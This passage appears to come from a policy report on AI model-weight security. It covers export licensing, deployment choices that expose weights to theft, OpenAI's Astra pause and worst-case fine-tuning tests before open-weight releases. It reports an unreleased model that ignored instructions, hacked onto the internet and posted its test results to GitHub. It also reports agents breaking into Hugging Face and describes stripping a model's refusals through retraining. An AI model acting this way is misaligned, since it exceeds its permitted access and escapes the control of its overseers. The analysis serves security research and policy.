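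Nobody knows how well licensing would work for model weights. BIS never enforced the one rule written for weights, so there are no applications, refusals or violations to study. The directive to Anthropic lasted less than three weeks and mainly concerned access. Chip controls are the best available comparison, and the November rule shows that companies had found a way around earlier ones by renting chips.

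Controls on who may hold a model's weights should be easier to follow than controls on who may use the model. A developer that transfers weights usually has only a few recipients, each with a contract and a known address, and has time to check who owns them. A company whose service has millions of accounts has to check strangers, many of whom sign up within minutes. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported suggest that a determined foreign lab can get past ordinary checks. The group that gained access to Mythos Preview reportedly used a contractor's credentials, so checking the contractor's nationality might not have exposed the group.

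The presumption in the chip rule might help here. If regulators applied it to models, a developer would need a licence whenever a reseller refused to identify its customers, which would give the developer a reason to find out who they are. This would discourage the grey market in access, but it would also burden the many resellers whose customers are harmless but who don't want to name them. It would not stop a buyer who gives the reseller a convincing false name.

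## How theft and transfer risk enter deployment decisions

The United States now has no licence rule specific to model weights, so developers mostly decide for themselves where copies of a model go. They make that decision in stages, starting long before release, and most stages make the weights accessible to more people or machines.

| Choice | New exposure to theft | How the developer can undo it |
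|---|---|---|
| Pause, with the file offline | A few custodians of the stored copy | Resume work |
| Train further | Researchers, training software, extra copies saved along the way | Delete the extra copies |
| Use the model internally | Staff accounts and AI agents on the internal network | Close accounts |
| Serve customers from its own machines | A constant flow of outgoing data in which a thief can hide the weights | Shut down the service |
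| Host with a cloud company | The cloud company's staff, suppliers and other sites | Have the host delete its copies, and trust that it did |
| Host abroad | Another state's police, spies and enemies | The same, if local law allows it |
| Install on a customer's premises | Anyone who can open the customer's servers | Recover or erase the hardware |
| Publish the weights | Everyone | Impossible |

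The order has exceptions. A start-up that rents all its machines exposes its weights to a cloud company from the first day of training, and a military site may be safer than the developer's own offices. But exposures accumulate, because a developer that makes a new copy usually keeps the old ones.

### Theft before release

Withholding a model from the public avoids only the risks in the later rows of the table, because the weights exist and employees use the model before any customer does. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how a malicious insider could use an otherwise well-behaved internal model to hand its weights to a foreign government. Researchers also often test versions without safeguards, and a thief who stole one wouldn't need to remove any refusals.

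The model may also find a way out of the company's network without a human thief. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model ignored instructions to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A weight thief would also need a way out of the network. But a terabyte of weights is far harder to upload than a page of results, and an egress limit might have stopped the larger transfer.

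State law does little about this stage. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, but Transformer reports that the summaries are private, don't have to meet any minimum standard and go to a single AI adviser. The Illinois audits don't start until January 2028.

### OpenAI's pause over Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model is at this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, including stronger protection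 and encryption of the weights.

OpenAI had already slowed down after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI gave no total cost but mentioned "great cost and delays". It estimated that the new monitoring of models' actions and reasoning needs about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

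OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and announced a limited release. Most customers would get Astra with strict safeguards, while a small group of testers would get access to its advanced hacking abilities. Defenders would get wider access later.

*Path to Astra* justifies the release by citing protections against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, but doesn't discuss weight theft as a separate danger. This is a serious omission, because OpenAI's monitoring and the model's refusals would do little to prevent misuse of a stolen copy. The isolated networks that OpenAI built to contain its models should also make theft harder, but neither the August nor the September announcement specifies how capable an attacker the weight protections are meant to stop.

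Letting only testers use Astra doesn't help much against theft either. It changes who may ask the model for an attack on a browser, but the weights still have to be on servers that handle customers' requests.

### Customers and their owners

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its existing ban on customers in China and some other places to businesses controlled by owners in those places. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) applies the ban wherever the business operates, and includes any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported region. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, though the new part was the ownership test.

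Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their managers want. It also feared that customers would distil its models and that their work would end up serving the Chinese military.

The word "indirectly" matters when ownership runs through intermediate firms. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singaporean firm that owns 60% of a London one, the Chinese company's share of the London firm is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, but it can control both. Anthropic's wording also covers ownership structures that give such control, so it should apply to the London firm. A customer can still evade it by lying about its owners, as the 24,000 fraudulent accounts Anthropic reported five months later suggest.

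The rule restricts access, since Anthropic doesn't sell its weights. The main reason for the rule would apply even more strongly to a transfer of weights, because Anthropic couldn't reverse it by closing an account.

### Copies on other people's premises

Under an agreement with the US national laboratories, OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to install one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a government supercomputer at Los Alamos. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported in August 2025 that o3 was running there. The model runs on the laboratory's chips, so a copy of the weights must be on its premises.

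The main security term made public is that Venado would move to a secure, classified network that Los Alamos National Laboratory shares with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. That keeps out most ordinary hackers, and a nuclear weapons laboratory has more experience with foreign spies than an AI company does. But OpenAI presumably sees much less of how people use the model. This is a reasonable tradeoff with this customer, but a bank might not be able to protect a copy equally well.

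Stargate UAE, a planned data centre in Abu Dhabi, raises harder problems. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* says that it is the first foreign site in the company's data-centre programme and that OpenAI developed the agreement with the US government. Gulf News' *Stargate UAE* says that the Emirati company G42 will build the site, OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, and Cisco will supply "zero-trust" security, which checks every request, including those from inside the network. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, G42 probably owns the chips. If so, American operators would run the model on an Emirati company's hardware.

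Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* adds that the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China in return for American chips and other technology. That lowers the risk that a Chinese partner gets access to the weights, but not the risk from the Emirati state, whose national security adviser controls G42. American leverage may also weaken. A US rule of July 2026 lets G42 and its subsidiary Core42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). To keep buying after that, they must either become "American companies", a term the rule doesn't define, or apply to BIS for a licence.

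War has since become the more urgent problem. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' sources say the wider campus around Stargate will probably become a network of smaller sites across the country, some perhaps underground. Spreading out the sites protects against missiles but may increase the risk of theft, because each site that runs the model needs its own copy of the weights and its own guards.

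OpenAI may not yet have committed to leasing the data center in the UAE. In September, ПРАЙМ's *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hadn't signed a lease and had put its plans on hold. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making good progress on the infrastructure. In mid-November, Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction.

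### Testing the worst case before publication

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the experiment. Developers had usually tested whether an open model refused harmful requests, which reveals little about what it can do after someone retrains it. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and several million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

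They first used reinforcement learning to reward the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model stayed about as capable as before.

The researchers then tried to add dangerous skills. For biology, they trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions. They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed o3, which the company rated below its High danger level, and of open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

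| Field | Against o3 | Against open models | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Generally the best, often by little | Below experts at finding errors in protocols |
| Biology, tests with the nonprofit SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with web search | Not compared with the newest Moonshot and Alibaba models |
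| Hacking | Worse on professional-level puzzles | No comparison | No success in simulated networks without hints |

Extra attempts helped the model with hacking, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

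OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add little to what open models already offered. The comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's relative danger, since nobody gave the rival models the same harmful training. But the test may have understated the danger in other ways, because the training data were limited, the tools were simple, and the researchers didn't restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out before training.

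METR (2025) reviewed the method under a confidentiality agreement and made 17 recommendations, each of which OpenAI had to be able to carry out within 14 working days. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but METR's table lists eight as implemented, including five of the six most urgent. The other urgent recommendation was to set a clear public rule for when a model counts as High risk. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but didn't reveal them, so outsiders can check the scores but not whether a bad score would have stopped the release. METR wasn't asked whether OpenAI should publish the weights at all.

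In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that comparing a new model with existing ones sets a standard that shifts with each release. If every release may beat the best open model by three points on a dangerous skill, ten releases can raise the open frontier by 30 points, even though no single release looks important. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend also judging absolute danger. Özcan and colleagues also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similar models within weeks without comparable tests.

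### Open releases since gpt-oss

At least one Chinese developer has since also delayed a release on safety grounds. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and vetted security partners tested the model for two weeks before the company published the weights. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, told Reuters he knew of no earlier Chinese lab that had publicly justified a delay this way, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

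 Concordia later wrote a framework for open releases with Z.ai, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the claim is easy to check.

GLM-5.3 also casts doubt on how long a worst-case test stays valid. According to Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training. Its scores for exploiting flaws more than doubled, and its hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. Anyone with enough skill and money could have tried similar training on the published GLM-5.2. OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss had barely improved that model's hacking ability, but given GLM-5.3's gains, a developer shouldn't assume that one failed attempt marks the limit.

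*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes worst-case retraining a necessary step before a model is published. It sorts models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for staged or restricted release, and a red zone for suspended release. Tse and colleagues want lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because one skilled team can strip an open model's safeguards and share the result with everyone else. They leave the final decision to overall judgement, so two developers could put the same model in different zones.

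They also favour filtering dangerous material out of the training data, citing studies in which this made models much harder to retrain for harmful uses. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss and saw no clear effect, possibly because halving was too little.

### A decision worked through

A hypothetical developer has a new model that finds unknown flaws in well-protected software and writes working attacks. No open model can do this, but the developer expects one to catch up in six months. The developer's security meets SL3, but the most likely thief is a state that could get past it. Customers want to use the model on the developer's own servers and through a domestic cloud company. The operator of a foreign data centre and an allied defence ministry each want a copy.

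The developer estimates that a theft during those six months would do $20 billion of harm to the world. It then compares the value of each option, including the benefit to customers, with the added chance of theft:

break-even chance = value of the option ÷ harm from a theft

All the figures are invented.

| Option | Added chance of theft | Expected harm | Value | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
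| Pause, with the file offline | 0.5% | $100 million | None | None |
| Train further and use internally | 2.5% | $500 million | $2 billion | 10% |
| Serve from its own machines | 1% | $200 million | $1.5 billion | 7.5% |
| Domestic cloud company | 2% | $400 million | $1 billion | 5% |
| Foreign data centre | 5% | $1 billion | $300 million | 1.5% |
| Ministry's premises | 2% | $400 million | $300 million | 1.5% |
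| Publication | 100% | At least $20 billion | $500 million | 2.5% |

On these figures, the developer should keep working on the model, as long as staff and AI agents can query it but not copy its weights. It can serve customers from its own machines, starting with vetted defenders, once an egress limit is in place and its misuse safeguards have passed testing. The cloud company can have a copy if it uses few sites and the developer releases the decryption key only to listed machines.

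The developer should delay using the foreign data centre until better protection cuts the added risk below 1.5%, or until open models have similar abilities. The arguments for and against the ministry's request are more evenly balanced. The developer could offer the ministry access to the domestic servers now, and install a copy later if the ministry provides an isolated network, two-person access and regular inspections. Publication has to wait until open models have similar abilities and a worst-case test finds little added danger.

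If the developer uses the model internally, serves it and hosts it with the cloud company, the chance of losing a copy in six months is

1 − 0.995 × 0.975 × 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 5.9%.

With internal use alone it would still be 3%, so refusing to release the model would remove only about half the risk.

The decision on internal use depends on whether the added chance of theft is above or below 10%. RAND's lowest score covers everything up to 20%, so expert scores of that kind can't show which side of 10% the chance is on. The developer also has to count harm to other people. If it counted only the tenth of the $20 billion that might fall on itself, the foreign data centre would seem to bring in $300 million against $100 million in expected harm, and the developer would go ahead.

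### Holding back when rivals don't

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that promise in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now plans to delay development mainly when it has a significant lead, because it thinks that if it stopped on its own, less careful rivals would set the pace.

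Whether that argument works for theft depends partly on how many thieves there are. Suppose two companies have equally capable models and each has a 6% chance of losing its weights to separate, independent attackers. The chance that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.94² ≈ 12%. If one company holds back and never builds its model, the chance falls by about half, to 6%. But a single spy agency that needs only one copy and attacks only one company has a 6% chance whether or not the other company holds back.

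Critics of the change can reply that a firm promise gave Anthropic a reason to improve its security before it needed to. They can add that without one, a company under commercial pressure can use a close rival as an excuse to carry on. But the old promise was also weak, because Anthropic defined "adequate" itself and could narrow the definition, as it did for insiders in 2025. In the new policy, Anthropic is more candid about what it will do under competition, but it makes fewer commitments that outsiders can hold it to.

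Developers can evidently tolerate short unilateral delays. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest training run for weeks while Chinese labs, Axios reported, kept training open models to be better at hacking. Improving weight security would take much longer. RAND expects a company to need six to 12 months to reach SL3, and by then open models might well have caught up with the model it was holding back.
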